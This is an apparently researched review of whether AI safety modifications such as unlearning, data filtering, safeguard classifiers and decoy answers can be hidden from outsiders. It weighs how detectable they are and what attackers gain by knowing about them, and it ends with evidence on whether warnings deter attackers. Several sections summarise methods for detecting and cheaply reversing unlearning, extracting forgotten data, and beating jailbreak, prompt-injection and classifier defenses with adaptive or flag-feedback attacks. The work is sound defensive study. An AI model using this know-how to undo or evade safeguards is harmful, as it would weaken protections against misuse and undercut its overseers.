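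*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) argues that Iraq's leaders were trapped by their earlier lies rather than mainly bluffing. In its account, they had lied for so long that they could no longer convince anyone by telling the truth. Both admitting more about the old weapons and continuing to deny them made other countries less likely to lift their sanctions. The leaders also had trouble controlling their subordinates. The Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma* notes that Iraqi officials kept acting as if they had something to hide even after Saddam ordered full cooperation with inspectors in August 1995.

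An AI company that uses decoys wants attackers to think they have broken its model, but customers, journalists and regulators may see the same answers and draw the same conclusion. Reports that the model is easy to break could then attract more attackers. If the company replies that the answers were fake, it exposes the decoys, and outsiders may reasonably suspect that it is making excuses for a real failure.

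The company could tell auditors about the decoys in advance and record every one it sends, so that the auditors can check its explanation later. That would solve much of the problem, but more people would know about the decoys.

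## Can a safety modification be hidden at all?

Hiding a safety modification, or disguising it with decoys, works only if outsiders don't find it on their own. Researchers have studied this most closely for unlearning, where detection depends heavily on whether outsiders can inspect the model's internals.

### Detecting that a model has forgotten something

Chen and colleagues took four chat models, with 7 billion to 34 billion parameters, and made each forget hazardous knowledge in two ways.

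*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) scrambles the model's internal activity when a dangerous topic comes up. For a text x on such a topic, training minimizes

‖M(x) − c · v‖²

where M(x) is the activity at a chosen layer of the network, v is a fixed random direction and c sets its strength. Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, looked inside one such model. On hazardous prompts its activity departed sharply from the original's at layer 8, the layer that training had targeted. They describe the effect as injecting "junk" in hazardous contexts and otherwise doing nothing.

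*Negative preference optimization* (NPO) works on the model's outputs instead. It penalizes the model by

−(2/β) · log σ(−β · log r)

where r is how likely the new model is to produce a forbidden text, divided by how likely the original was, and β sets how sharply the penalty responds. With β = 1, the penalty is about 1.39 if the text is as likely as before and about 0.02 if it is a hundred times less likely.

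Chen and colleagues then asked the original and unlearned versions of each model the same questions, and trained small neural networks to tell which version had produced each answer. One detector used the text of the answer, and another used the model's internal activity just before it chose each token. The hard test used prompts unrelated to the removed knowledge, since an outsider may not know what to ask about.

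NPO was easy to detect from text alone, with accuracy of about 99% or more, because it damages the model's answers on every subject. RMU is subtler. Two pages on Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, list the text detector's accuracy on RMU, where guessing would score 50%: *RMU Unlearning Detection on MMLU (test)* and *Unlearning Detection on UltraChat (test)*.

| Model treated with RMU | Parameters | Exam questions | Everyday chat |
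|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 7 billion | 53.7% | 50.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 78.9% | 67.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 76.9% | 65.1% |
| Yi | 34 billion | 95.8% | 87.5% |

For RMU, the paper's headline figure of over 90% applies to detection from internal activity, or from the largest model's exam answers. The text detector was nearly useless on Zephyr. Wizwand's *Unlearning Detection on UltraChat* reports that the detector that read internal activity scored above 99% on chat prompts for all four models.

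Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are easier to detect. Most of the evidence for this is the gap between Zephyr and Yi. Qwen was slightly harder to detect than Llama despite being nearly twice the size, and the models belong to four different families, so something other than size may explain the pattern.

These figures are for single answers, and an outsider can collect many. The Llama detector was right about 67.6% of chat answers. If its mistakes were independent and equally common for both versions, a majority vote over 101 answers would be right more than 99.9% of the time. But the mistakes are probably not independent, because a detector that misreads a model's style may misread it every time. Collecting more answers also doesn't help when a detector is right only half the time, as with Zephyr on everyday chat.

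### Why the trace survives

The RMU version of Yi answered a question about clustering algorithms correctly and explained its answer sensibly, so a reader would notice nothing odd. Unlearning still leaves a trace because it changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks.

To locate it, Chen and colleagues found the direction along which a model's internal activity varies most, and compared where the two versions fell along it. For NPO, the versions differed clearly in the final layer. For RMU, they did not differ clearly there, but they differed in the earlier layers that RMU had altered. Across 3,000 exam questions, the two versions of Yi differed in several layers.

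The RMU detector still worked on the final layer, so some difference must persist there in a form that no single direction captures. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a map on which the two versions form separate clusters. They gave the mapping method the correct labels, though, so the separation is weaker evidence than the detector's accuracy on prompts it had never seen.

Training the detector required both the original model and the unlearned one, because it learned from labeled answers by each. Its performance also depended on the mix of training questions. A Llama detector trained only on questions about hazardous knowledge scored 95% on other such questions, but 52% on exam questions and 55% on chat. Training on an equal mixture of hazardous and general questions raised its scores to 79% on exam questions and 68% on chat.

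Many outsiders have only the finished model. They could put another model through unlearning, train a detector on it, and hope the detector also works on the model they have. Chen and colleagues tried this using internal activity, with mixed results. Of four detectors tested on Qwen, three scored above 95% and one scored 49%, according to Wizwand's *RMU-unlearning detection Qwen2.5-14B (test)*. On Llama, the best scored 99.6% and the others between 75% and 82%, according to Wizwand's *RMU Unlearning Detection on Llama-3.1-8B (test)*. Detectors trained on Llama transferred worst. In their conference poster, Chen and colleagues call the generalization strong, which is fair for most of the pairs. But an outsider who had never seen the original model would have trouble telling a good detector from one that does no better than chance.

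The detector chose between only two options, original or unlearned, so its accuracy doesn't show that it could tell unlearning from other kinds of training. Commercial models go through many rounds of training, most of which have nothing to do with removing knowledge.

### Detecting what it forgot

Attackers who know that a developer removed something from a model can infer that the model may be worth the effort, and they can learn much more if they know what was removed. If the developer removed particular facts because experts thought them too dangerous, attackers could use a list of those facts to decide what to look up elsewhere. If it removed them for privacy, the list would expose the people who wanted to be forgotten. Attackers learn little from discovering that a broad topic was removed, since anybody would guess that an AI company worries about biological weapons.

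Deepak and colleagues tested whether an outsider can identify what a model has unlearned. They made 258 unlearned models, most of which had forgotten a single question and answer about an invented author or a real public figure. The attacker received a list of candidate questions and had to pick the one the model had unlearned. The attacker therefore already knew that the model had unlearned something, which is what Chen and colleagues' detector tries to establish.

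*FUMA*, an earlier version of the paper by Mou, Deepak and colleagues, breaks down the results by what the attacker could use. With five candidates, random guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

| What the attacker uses | Correct first choice |
|---|---|
| Text of the answers, judged by GPT-4 | 22.5% |
| Probabilities the model assigns to tokens | 22.7% |
| The same probabilities, compared with the original model's | 49.3% |
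| Gradients across all the weights | 40.5% |
| Gradients in the added layers, compared with the rest | 99.0% |

A *gradient* measures how strongly further training on a question would change the model's weights. Unlearning strongly affects how the model handles one question but leaves similar questions mostly unchanged, creating a sharp local difference that gradients can reveal long afterwards. The best attack still identified the forgotten question among 1,000 candidates 98% of the time. A version that first narrowed down the topic, and so needed no list of candidates, found the question among 2,878 possibilities 90% of the time.

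The 99% depends on the attacker having access to separate *adapters*, the small sets of weights that Deepak and colleagues added to the model to do the unlearning. Their best attack compares the adapters with the rest of the model, but a developer could merge them into the main weights before release. The attacker would then have to reconstruct the adapters by subtracting the original model, or use the simpler gradient test, which was right about 40% of the time. Mou and colleagues expect their findings to extend to models altered without adapters, but left that for later work. All the models were versions of Llama-2 7B, which was old by 2025.

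More thorough unlearning was easier to detect. When Mou and colleagues removed 20 related facts instead of one, the correct candidate's lead over the runner-up grew about twentyfold. They compare this to the Streisand effect, in which trying to suppress information draws attention to it. They caution that other unlearning methods may behave differently.

Text and token probabilities were almost useless in these tests, yet Chen and colleagues identified forgotten material with over 70% accuracy from output statistics, such as how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens. The results probably differ because the models failed in different ways. Deepak and colleagues' models replaced the forgotten answer with a plausible wrong one, whereas an RMU model, when asked about the forbidden topic, tends to produce nonsense that an attacker can notice with little or no statistical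 analysis.

### Traces of other training

Unlearning is one case of narrow *fine-tuning*, further training of a finished model on a limited subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues studied 33 narrowly fine-tuned models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). Other researchers had trained 13 of them to do things like give risky financial advice, love cats, or hide a secret word. The team trained the remaining 20 to believe false facts about subjects such as baking. They ran the original and altered versions on random web text and averaged the difference in internal activity over the first five tokens. When they amplified that difference in the altered model as it wrote, the model produced text resembling its fine-tuning data, even in reply to unrelated requests.

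An AI agent with access to these results identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many exchanges. For details of the training, the rates were 30% and 1%. The method also worked when the comparison model predated chat training, so an outsider may not need the version from immediately before the change.

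By contrast, ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects at once, left little or no trace that the method could detect. This suggests that refusal training mixed into a large general program would be harder to detect this way than a separate round of training on one subject.

One method did detect refusal training directly from the weights. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) subtracts the original model's weights from the altered model's and finds the directions in which they changed most. It then looks for inputs that produce unusual activity along those directions. In the publicly released Llama and Qwen models, about 5% of the directions related to refusals, compared with under 2% in the OLMo model. For refusals, the method is more useful for studying how the training works than for discovering it, since anyone can find out that a model refuses by asking it for something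 forbidden.

The method also works on unlearning. It flagged 95% of answers on forbidden subjects from a model whose developers had scrambled its handling of harmful content, 91% from a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books, and 36% from an RMU version of Zephyr. It wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of ordinary conversations. An investigator doesn't have to guess the subject in advance, as long as it appears in the chat logs they use. When Zhong and Raghunathan ran general chat logs through the Harry Potter model, many of the conversations that stood out were about Harry Potter. Without the original model, the method's success ranged from perfect to near random.

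### Detecting changes to a hosted model

Customers of a hosted model can study how the service behaves, though they cannot subtract weights. In *Peering Behind the Shield*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which *guardrail*, or safeguard classifier, a service uses. They used prompts tailored to particular guardrails and measured how closely the service's reactions matched what each guardrail would do. When the candidates were four open-source guardrails, the test identified the right one every time in several scenarios. A company that builds its own classifier is probably less exposed, because outsiders have no copy to tailor the prompts to. They may still discover that the company uses a classifier, but not which one or how it works.

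Other tests look for changes to the model itself. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses a *two-sample test*. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then calculates how often two batches of answers from a single model would differ by as much as these do. If that would happen less than, say, 5% of the time, the tester concludes that the service is running something else. The study's million answers include some from compressed and watermarked versions of five models, so the test is meant to detect subtler changes than swapping out the whole model.

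*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied this test to three "shadow APIs," unofficial services that offer access to well-known models. One service's answers, sold as coming from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, differed from the official models' answers on both a mathematics test and a science test. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a pass covers only the prompts that the tester tried. Someone who tests an unchanged service every week at the 5% level should also expect two or three false alarms a year.

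A silent safeguard can easily escape such a test. At Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% of traffic for the hidden one in Fable 5, the chance that none of 1,000 typical requests would trigger it is

0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 74%

Even if one did, a single weakened answer among 1,000 would hardly change the statistics. A tester who suspected the right subject could ask only about AI research and would have a much better chance of detecting the change. But they would still need answers from the model without the safeguard for comparison, and for a proprietary model only the company can produce those. Nor could they use answers saved from before the change, because this safeguard was there from the first day.

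### What would leave less to find?

Mixing ordinary material into the training makes the traces of narrow fine-tuning much harder to interpret. In Minder and colleagues' tests, adding one ordinary document for every ten specialized ones weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts, their AI agent could no longer reliably work out what the training was for. The mixing also made some models learn the intended material less well. Developers may not be able to hide unlearning this way, because Chen and colleagues detected it even though it already includes ordinary material, in the part of the formula that preserves other abilities.

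Retraining the model from scratch without the unwanted data would be more thorough. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term “Machine Unlearning” Is Overused in LLMs*, point out that unlearning originally meant matching that result. If R is the training data without the material to forget, the original definition requires

Dist(L(Θ_unlearned), L(Θ_R)) ≤ τ

where Θ_R is a model trained only on R, L(Θ) is the range of models the procedure could produce, with their probabilities, and τ is a small tolerance. With a tolerance of zero, nobody could tell from the finished model that it had ever contained the material. Yoon and colleagues complain that researchers now use the same word for refusal, suppression and editing. RMU misses the original goal by design, because a model that had never read about a subject would be ignorant of it, not incoherent.

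Even retraining from scratch can reveal what was removed if outsiders can also use the old model. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* describes an attack that extracts the removed data from a retrained model when the token scores of both versions are available. Retraining a large model is also too expensive to repeat whenever a developer finds something else to remove.

Data filtering avoids this problem if the developer filters before training its first version, because there is no unfiltered model to compare it with and no later round of training to detect. An outsider may still become suspicious if a model discusses immunology fluently but knows nothing about certain viruses. However, the outsider can't easily tell a deliberate filter from a subject that the training data happened to cover badly. Researchers have built a benchmark, SVELA, for the difficult task of telling facts a model has forgotten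 from facts it never learned. Berta and Cerquitelli, in *Eraserhead at SVELA*, approach this task using statistics on the scores a model gives to possible next tokens.

Evidence that unlearning can leave little trace is still limited. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) reports a method that scored 0.99 for forgetting, where the ideal is 1.00, without making the model less useful. The paper checks for traces inside the model as well as leaks in its answers, which is better than checking answers alone. But a method that scores well on a chosen measure of traces might still be detected by someone who trains a new detector on the finished model, as Chen and colleagues did. Results also differed between standard models and reasoning models.

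Work on image recognition is similarly inconclusive. Hsu et al. (2025), in *The Unseen Threat*, found that a model could often still recognize slightly altered copies of images it had been trained to forget. They argue that some of this recognition is inevitable in high-dimensional settings, but report that an extra training step prevented it on the benchmarks they used. Mou and colleagues suggest training a language model on several plausible alternatives to the forgotten fact, so that it becomes uncertain instead of having a noticeable gap in its knowledge. That might be harder to detect, but it would also teach the model falsehoods, which carries some of the same risks as decoys.

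### Open weights and text-only access

| Modification | With open weights | With text only |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | Very likely detectable, especially beside the original | From near chance to near certainty, depending on method and model |
| Refusal training | Partly readable in the weights, and obvious in use | Obvious in use |
| Data filtering | A gap in knowledge, with no later training to detect | The same gap |
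| Classifier on the developer's server | Not part of the download | Noticeable when it blocks; a narrow silent one may escape notice |

The developer of an open-weight model should assume that somebody will detect any unlearning in it. Existing tests work better on some models than others, but people can keep trying new ones on their own copies for years. They may also learn roughly what the developer removed. An auditor could use the same methods.

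Hiding a modification is much more realistic in a hosted model, at least when the modification is narrow and doesn't make the answers incoherent. The developer can help hide it by limiting the token probabilities it returns and by withdrawing older versions. Both measures make it harder to compare probabilities from the older and modified versions, which more than doubled the success rate in Mou and colleagues' tests. Withdrawing a version works only if its weights were never public.

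## How much does knowing about a defense help an attacker?

An attacker who detects a trace of unlearning knows that the model may contain suppressed knowledge but still has to recover it. How much this helps depends mainly on how much effort a recovery attempt takes.

### Knowing that a defense exists

Suppose an attacker can download 100 models. Five contain dangerous knowledge that their developers suppressed, and the other 95 never learned it. A recovery attempt costs $500 and always works on the five. A test for traces of unlearning costs $20 and is right 90% of the time, roughly the accuracy Chen and colleagues reported.

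An attacker who attempts recovery on all 100 models spends $50,000. One who tests them first spends $2,000 on tests, which on average flag 4.5 of the five modified models and 9.5 of the other 95. Recovery attempts on those 14 models cost another $7,000, so the attacker finds four or five of the modified models for about $9,000. If the five developers announce their modifications, the attacker can skip the tests and spend only $2,500.

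These savings shrink as attempts get cheaper. If an attempt costs C dollars, trying every model costs 100C and testing first costs 2,000 + 14C, so testing first saves money only when an attempt costs more than about $23.

| Cost of one attempt | Try all 100 | Test first | Rely on announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $50,000 | $9,000 | $2,500 |
| $50 | $5,000 | $2,700 | $250 |
| $2 | $200 | $2,028 | $10 |

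The lower rows are closer to real prices for small models. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a full run of the retraining attack in *Deep Ignorance* costs about $50 in computing time. That run took 10,000 steps on a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Retraining can usually reverse unlearning within a few hundred steps, which would cost $1 or $2 at the same rate. At that price, an attacker would do better to attack every model than to test any of them, and the announcements would save only $190. Attacks on much larger models cost more, so a clue about which ones to attack may still be valuable.

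Attackers also learn less from announcements when safeguards are common. If 80 of the 100 models contained suppressed knowledge, knowing which ones would only reduce the cost of a search from $50,000 to $40,000. Attackers probably already assume that any major developer has modified its models.

Announcing what a model has unlearned could save an attacker some work. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, found that models regained forgotten material fastest when retrained on that same material, though related or even unrelated text also worked. But attackers can sometimes identify the subject without an announcement. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026) describes how to identify the concepts erased from an image generator by comparing its edited weights with the public originals, without generating any images or knowing which unlearning method the developer used.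 For language models, *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) reports that an attacker can reconstruct many of the forgotten questions even when the model no longer gives the answers.

An earlier copy of the model also helps an attacker. In *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*, comparing the versions from before and after data was removed doubled attackers' success at extracting that data in some tests.

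### Knowing how a defense works

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defenses for language models. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others were meant to stop *prompt injections*, which are instructions hidden in an email or web page that make a model act against its user's interests. The developers of most of these defenses had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defense and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

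Defenses often did much worse against adapted attacks than against a fixed set. For one model trained to ignore injected instructions, 2% of the fixed attacks succeeded, compared with 96% of the adapted ones. For two defenses that gave the model extra instructions or markers, the attack success rate rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. Of four separate detectors, three let through more than 90% of the adapted attacks and the fourth let through 71%.

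Not all of this can be credited to knowing the design. The attackers also had far more computing power than the original testers had allowed for, and they could see the detectors' confidence scores, which a commercial service can hide. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defense could fail, not how much effort that would take, so their results are little help in estimating c, the attacker's cost.

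One of their tests does come close to isolating the value of knowing the design. A defense called MELON relies on a check that attackers are not supposed to know about. An automated attack with no information about the check succeeded 76% of the time, and one with full knowledge of MELON's published description and code succeeded 95% of the time. Disclosure therefore reduced the share of attacks that MELON stopped from 24% to 5%. That was most of its protection, but MELON had stopped few attacks even when the attacker knew nothing about the check. This result covers one defense on one model, and a stronger defense might lose more or less.

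The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants, who together beat every defense they faced, even with limited information about the system and limited feedback from it. In a smaller comparison, the automated attack succeeded in 69% of the scenarios, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. A secret design may therefore delay one attacker but do little against many attackers trying different ideas.

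These results support Carlini and colleagues' 2019 advice to test every defense against an attacker who knows about it. But the results don't show that a weak defense is useless. Nasr and colleagues think detectors are still worth having because they block some unsophisticated attackers, who are also the least likely to read a technical description.

### Unlearning has few secrets to lose

An attacker who wants to reverse unlearning hardly needs to know how it works. Xu and colleagues tested six common unlearning methods on two models with 6 and 7 billion parameters, and then briefly retrained the models to see what came back. They measured the loss that remained as

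Δ = E(θ₀) − E(θᵣ)

where E is the model's accuracy on the material it was supposed to forget, θ₀ is the original model and θᵣ is the model after unlearning and brief retraining. If Δ is close to zero, the forgetting was reversible.

One of the two models originally scored 78.9% on this material. A typical method lowered the score to between 66% and 71%, depending on how aggressively the researchers applied it. A single pass of retraining on the forgotten material then raised the score to about 77%, roughly two percentage points below the original, so the method had mostly suppressed the knowledge rather than erased it.

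More aggressive unlearning can make the loss of knowledge permanent, but it can also damage the model's other abilities. When Xu and colleagues made a model handle many removal requests in a row, some methods damaged those abilities so badly that retraining couldn't repair them. Developers want to permanently remove only the target knowledge, and the researchers found just one case that seemed to achieve this. Their main tests used scientific abstracts, computer code and mathematics problems. Dangerous knowledge might behave differently, although other studies have also reversed unlearning of hazardous biology with little retraining.

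People can even undo a safeguard without knowing it exists. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested *circuit breaking*, which scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous subjects. Retraining the model on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly made the safeguard ineffective. A company that adapted such a model to its own documents could disable the safeguard by accident. Hiding the safeguard would not prevent this, and might make it more likely, because the company would have no reason to check whether it still worked.

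### What an informed attacker still lacks

Data filtering held up much better against the same treatment. O'Brien and colleagues built their filter's list of suspicious terms from a collection of 24,453 biology documents, then attacked the filtered models by retraining them on that collection. An attacker would learn less than this from any public announcement. The filtered models still withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with the best safeguards added after training. Retraining on Wikipedia text also didn't restore the missing knowledge.

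An attacker who knows about the filter still has to supply the knowledge the model never learned, but this may not be expensive. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 training steps is not very many, and anyone who can run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. The $50 estimate from Maiwald and colleagues, however, assumes that the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to retrain a model.

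Getting the data may be the hard part. The collection used in these attacks is part of a set of research materials, including the test questions, that cost more than $200,000 to produce. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on good data, and probably more for dangerous material than for the fairly harmless substitute in their tests. But an attacker would pay only once and could use the data on many models.

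Filtering is a much weaker defense where the data is already public. Maiwald and colleagues trained models to predict the properties of proteins, using data that excluded all viral proteins and their close relatives. This made the models worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins, and the largest models lost the most performance. Retraining on the missing sequences, most of which anyone can download, restored almost all of the loss. Retraining the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, cost between $47 and $79. The smaller models cost less to retrain, so the price might become a real obstacle for much larger ones.

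A developer can therefore safely reveal that it filtered its data, which subjects it removed and roughly how the filter works. It should not publish the removed documents, because they would give an attacker a ready-made training set. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the filtered-out documents. Maiwald and colleagues withheld their models and retraining code.

Newer methods force an attacker to do more retraining. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. It took about ten times as much retraining to give the filtered models medical knowledge as it did for models treated with a leading unlearning method. Filtering also worked better on larger models. At 1.8 billion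 parameters, the filtered model was no better at medicine than an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the data and also repeatedly trained the model away from medical text while it was still learning everything else. They then measured how much medical text each roughly 1-billion-parameter model needed to match an unfiltered one.

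| Defense | Medical text needed, in tokens |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then unlearning with RMU | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual words and phrases | 0.23 million |
| Filtering, with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

Suppression during training made the attack about 20 times longer, while unlearning afterwards lengthened it by less than half. But 2 million tokens is still so few that a single modern AI chip could process them for a model of this size in about a minute. On medical exam questions, the advantage over filtering words and phrases had also disappeared by the end of the longest attack. Encouragingly, resistance grew with model size, from about three times that of filtering in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest.

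Filtering has other gaps that secrecy would not close. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information included in a request. Adding circuit breaking helped, but none of the combined defenses survived an attack that both retrained the model and gave it the information. Filtering also seems to work on knowledge rather than on tendencies. Filtering toxic and harmful text from a smaller model's training data gave little protection against retraining, and some attacks worked better than they did without filtering.

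### False facts that survive disclosure

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether teaching the model something false would help more than leaving out the truth. They had another AI model rewrite the biology documents with errors. In one version the errors were subtle enough to fool a non-expert, and in the other they made the text close to nonsense. The researchers mixed these documents into the last stage of training.

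The false documents added almost nothing to filtering. In one test they slightly slowed retraining attacks, but in other tests the models trained on them often did better on the forbidden subject than models with filtering alone. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the language of biology to guess well on multiple-choice questions. They also rewrote each document separately, so the errors didn't form a consistent false picture.

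Training a model to give false answers has worked better for isolated facts. In *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout*, Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) protect a person's birthday, email address or home address by training a model on about ten examples that all give the same false value. They tested this on seven models against attackers who knew about the defense, could alter the weights and in some cases knew part of the answer, such as the year of birth. None of the attacks recovered the protected information.

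Knowing about this defense helps an attacker little because that knowledge doesn't reveal the true answer. An attacker who knows someone's birth year and knows that the model's date is false still has 364 possible dates. A false account of virology is much harder to maintain, since the facts are connected and the attacker can check many of them in a textbook. Ha and colleagues also assume that the real information is no longer online and that the attacker can't work it out from related facts, such as a neighbor's address.

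### Knowing whether each attempt was caught

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, by Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, describes a UK AI Security Institute attack that beat leading safeguard classifiers using only whether each request was flagged. Because the attack works without a description of the classifier, a company that keeps the design secret but announces every flag may be hiding the information that is less useful to an attacker. However, the paper also reports that the attack triggers so many flags that a company could notice it by monitoring requests together rather than one at a time.

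The value of hiding the flags depends on how easily the attacker can recognize a weakened answer. Suppose an attacker judges each answer correctly 70% of the time, whether or not it was weakened, and makes independent mistakes. A majority verdict over nine answers would then be right about 90% of the time. An attacker who is right only 55% of the time would need about 160 answers to be as accurate. Either attacker could learn roughly the same thing from a single notice. If the attacker recognizes weakened answers 95% of the time, hiding the flags adds almost no protection. A company could measure the effect by having its testers attack the same classifier with and without notices.

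A company that shows notices can limit how many any one person sees. An honest user might trigger a few flags a week, while an automated attack may need thousands. If an attack needs 1,000 flagged requests and the company suspends each account after ten, the attacker needs 100 accounts. At $30 per account, that adds $3,000 to the attack's cost, and the company gets 100 chances to notice that the accounts are connected. The limit doesn't work if accounts are free and anonymous, and a low limit would also get some honest biologists and security researchers suspended.

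None of this is possible with an open-weight model, because the attacker can test a private copy after every round of retraining and see how much knowledge has returned.

### Which knowledge matters most

The most damaging thing to reveal is different for each defense.

| Defense | What helps an attacker most | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning in an open-weight model | Which models have it, but only if attempts are expensive | Ordinary retraining reverses most methods |
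| Data filtering | The removed documents themselves | The attacker has to supply the missing knowledge |
| Classifier on a company's server | Whether it flagged each request | This feedback can guide an attack without any knowledge of the design |
| Hidden check, such as MELON | How it works | The attacker can plan around it |
| Decoy answers | That the company uses them | A suspicious attacker tests an apparent success instead of stopping |

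Saying only that a model has safeguards therefore helps an attacker little, unless a safeguard is a decoy, or recovery attempts are expensive and few models are worth attacking. Developers have more reason to be careful with notices about individual requests, but honest users need those notices more than any other disclosure.

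## Do visible defenses deter attackers?

Knowing about a defense can help an attacker break it, but it can also deter the attacker from trying. Field tests are needed to measure how large this deterrent effect is. The largest field test comparing warning with hiding used paper models of moths.

### Paper moths on six continents

For *Global selection on insect antipredator coloration* (2025), Medina, Exnerová and colleagues pinned 15,018 paper moths, each carrying a mealworm, to trees at 21 forest sites on six continents. Some moths were brown like bark, and others were orange and black, a typical warning pattern among insects. The rest were turquoise and black, an equally conspicuous but unusual pattern. Over eight days, birds apparently took 3,247 mealworms, or 21.6%.

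Birds attack bad-tasting prey too rarely to provide useful data, so all of these mealworms were edible and the orange moths' warning was false. The experiment measured how birds react to a warning before they know whether it is true, and how quickly they stop believing a false one.

No color was best everywhere. The biggest factor was how intensely birds were hunting, which the researchers measured by putting out mealworms without moths. At heavily hunted sites, where birds ate over 80% of these mealworms, the initial risk of attack was up to 50% higher for orange moths than for the others. Birds that compete for food can't risk passing up a doubtful meal. They also seemed slower to learn about the orange moths at these sites, so a new species with a real poison would probably lose many animals before its warning began to work. Warning colors did better where birds hunted less.

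*Warning colour or camouflage* (Max Planck Institute for Chemical Ecology, 2025) reports that camouflage worked better than warning colours where competition between predators was strong. But its advantage shrank during the experiment as birds learned that the camouflaged brown moths were food. It shrank faster where many local moths and butterflies were also camouflaged, probably because the birds there were already practiced at searching for such prey.

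Brown moths also survived better in dim light, where they were harder to see, but again the advantage faded. Medina and colleagues suggest that dim forests lack the moving shadows that keep changing how a camouflaged animal looks, so birds can learn its appearance more easily. This fits Swire's advice to keep changing a hidden defense. Orange moths survived about equally well in any light, and slightly better at first where real insects with similar colors were common.

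The mealworms were edible, so that study doesn't show whether the same pattern holds for prey that really are poisonous. An earlier field study suggests that it does. Aluthwattha, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Does spatial variation in predation pressure modulate selection for aposematism?*, examined butterflies at 11 sites in Sri Lanka and China for marks left by birds' beaks. Where birds hunted less, they attacked the most conspicuous poisonous species less than the others, but attacks on the most conspicuous species rose steeply as hunting increased. The least conspicuous poisonous species did better where hunting was heavy. Beak marks are an indirect measure because they record only the attacks that a butterfly survived.

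A real defense may not make up for being easy to find. In *High detectability costs select weak warning signals in chemically defended gregarious prey*, Koskenpato, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) studied pine sawfly larvae, which live in groups and defend themselves with a sticky, resinous fluid. They painted a yellow spot on some larvae and an inconspicuous green one on others, then left them on pine branches for five days, either alone or in groups of ten. The death rate was 64% higher for larvae with yellow spots. In separate analyses, the difference was clear only for larvae in groups, but just 40 of the 443 larvae were alone, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect on them.

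The yellow spots may have attracted predators that can tolerate the resin, as well as young birds, which are common in June and have not yet learned what to avoid. The birds also had only five days to learn what the new marking meant. Unpainted larvae are fairly inconspicuous until threatened. They then raise their heads and tails together, exposing their pale undersides, and may produce the fluid. Koskenpato and colleagues think this display may work as a warning at close range, but did not test its effect on predators.

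These results are at best a source of hypotheses about people. The most useful hypothesis is that attackers are more likely to heed a warning, rather than test it, when they have other ways to get what they want.

### Warning banners on hacked computers

Criminologists have tested warnings on real intruders with *honeypots*, computers set up to be broken into and to record what intruders do. A honeypot typically rejects a set number of password guesses, lets the intruder in, and then displays a warning banner or, in the control group, no banner.

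*Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Maimon, Alper and colleagues, 2014) reports two experiments, one that recorded 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers and another that recorded 3,768 on 502. The banner stated that unauthorized use was prohibited, that the owner monitored the system, and that intruders could face criminal penalties. It shortened intrusions, but it did not reduce their number or make intruders leave immediately.

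In a follow-up, *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, Wilson, Maimon and colleagues (2015) tested a much shorter banner saying that the system was under continuous surveillance. Intruders broke into 660 computers, and overall the banner made no significant difference to whether they typed anything on a first visit or came back. It did make them less likely to type commands during longer first visits, which the researchers describe as modest support for deterrence.

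CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime prevention programs, reviewed these two studies and a third, and rated warning banners "Ineffective." In the third, the banner had no significant effect on whether intruders explored the computer or changed who could use its files. Like the second 2014 experiment, that study used 502 computers and came from the same group of researchers, so the two may have used the same machines. If so, the evidence is somewhat weaker than three separate trials would provide.

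The rating is fair if the aim is to make intruders leave. Shortening a visit could still be worthwhile, because it gives the intruder less time to do damage. Criminologists call this *restrictive deterrence*: offenders continue but do less or take more care.

*System Trespasser Behavior after Exposure to Warning Messages* (Howell, Maimon and colleagues, 2017) found little evidence that warning banners, however worded, make intruders quicker to check for signs that somebody is watching. The study compared a moral appeal, a legal threat and a vague threat with a control group, using 478 attacks on 295 honeypots at a Chinese university. About 60% of intruders made such a check with their first command, whichever banner they saw. Only one of the 36 comparisons with the control group was statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about two.

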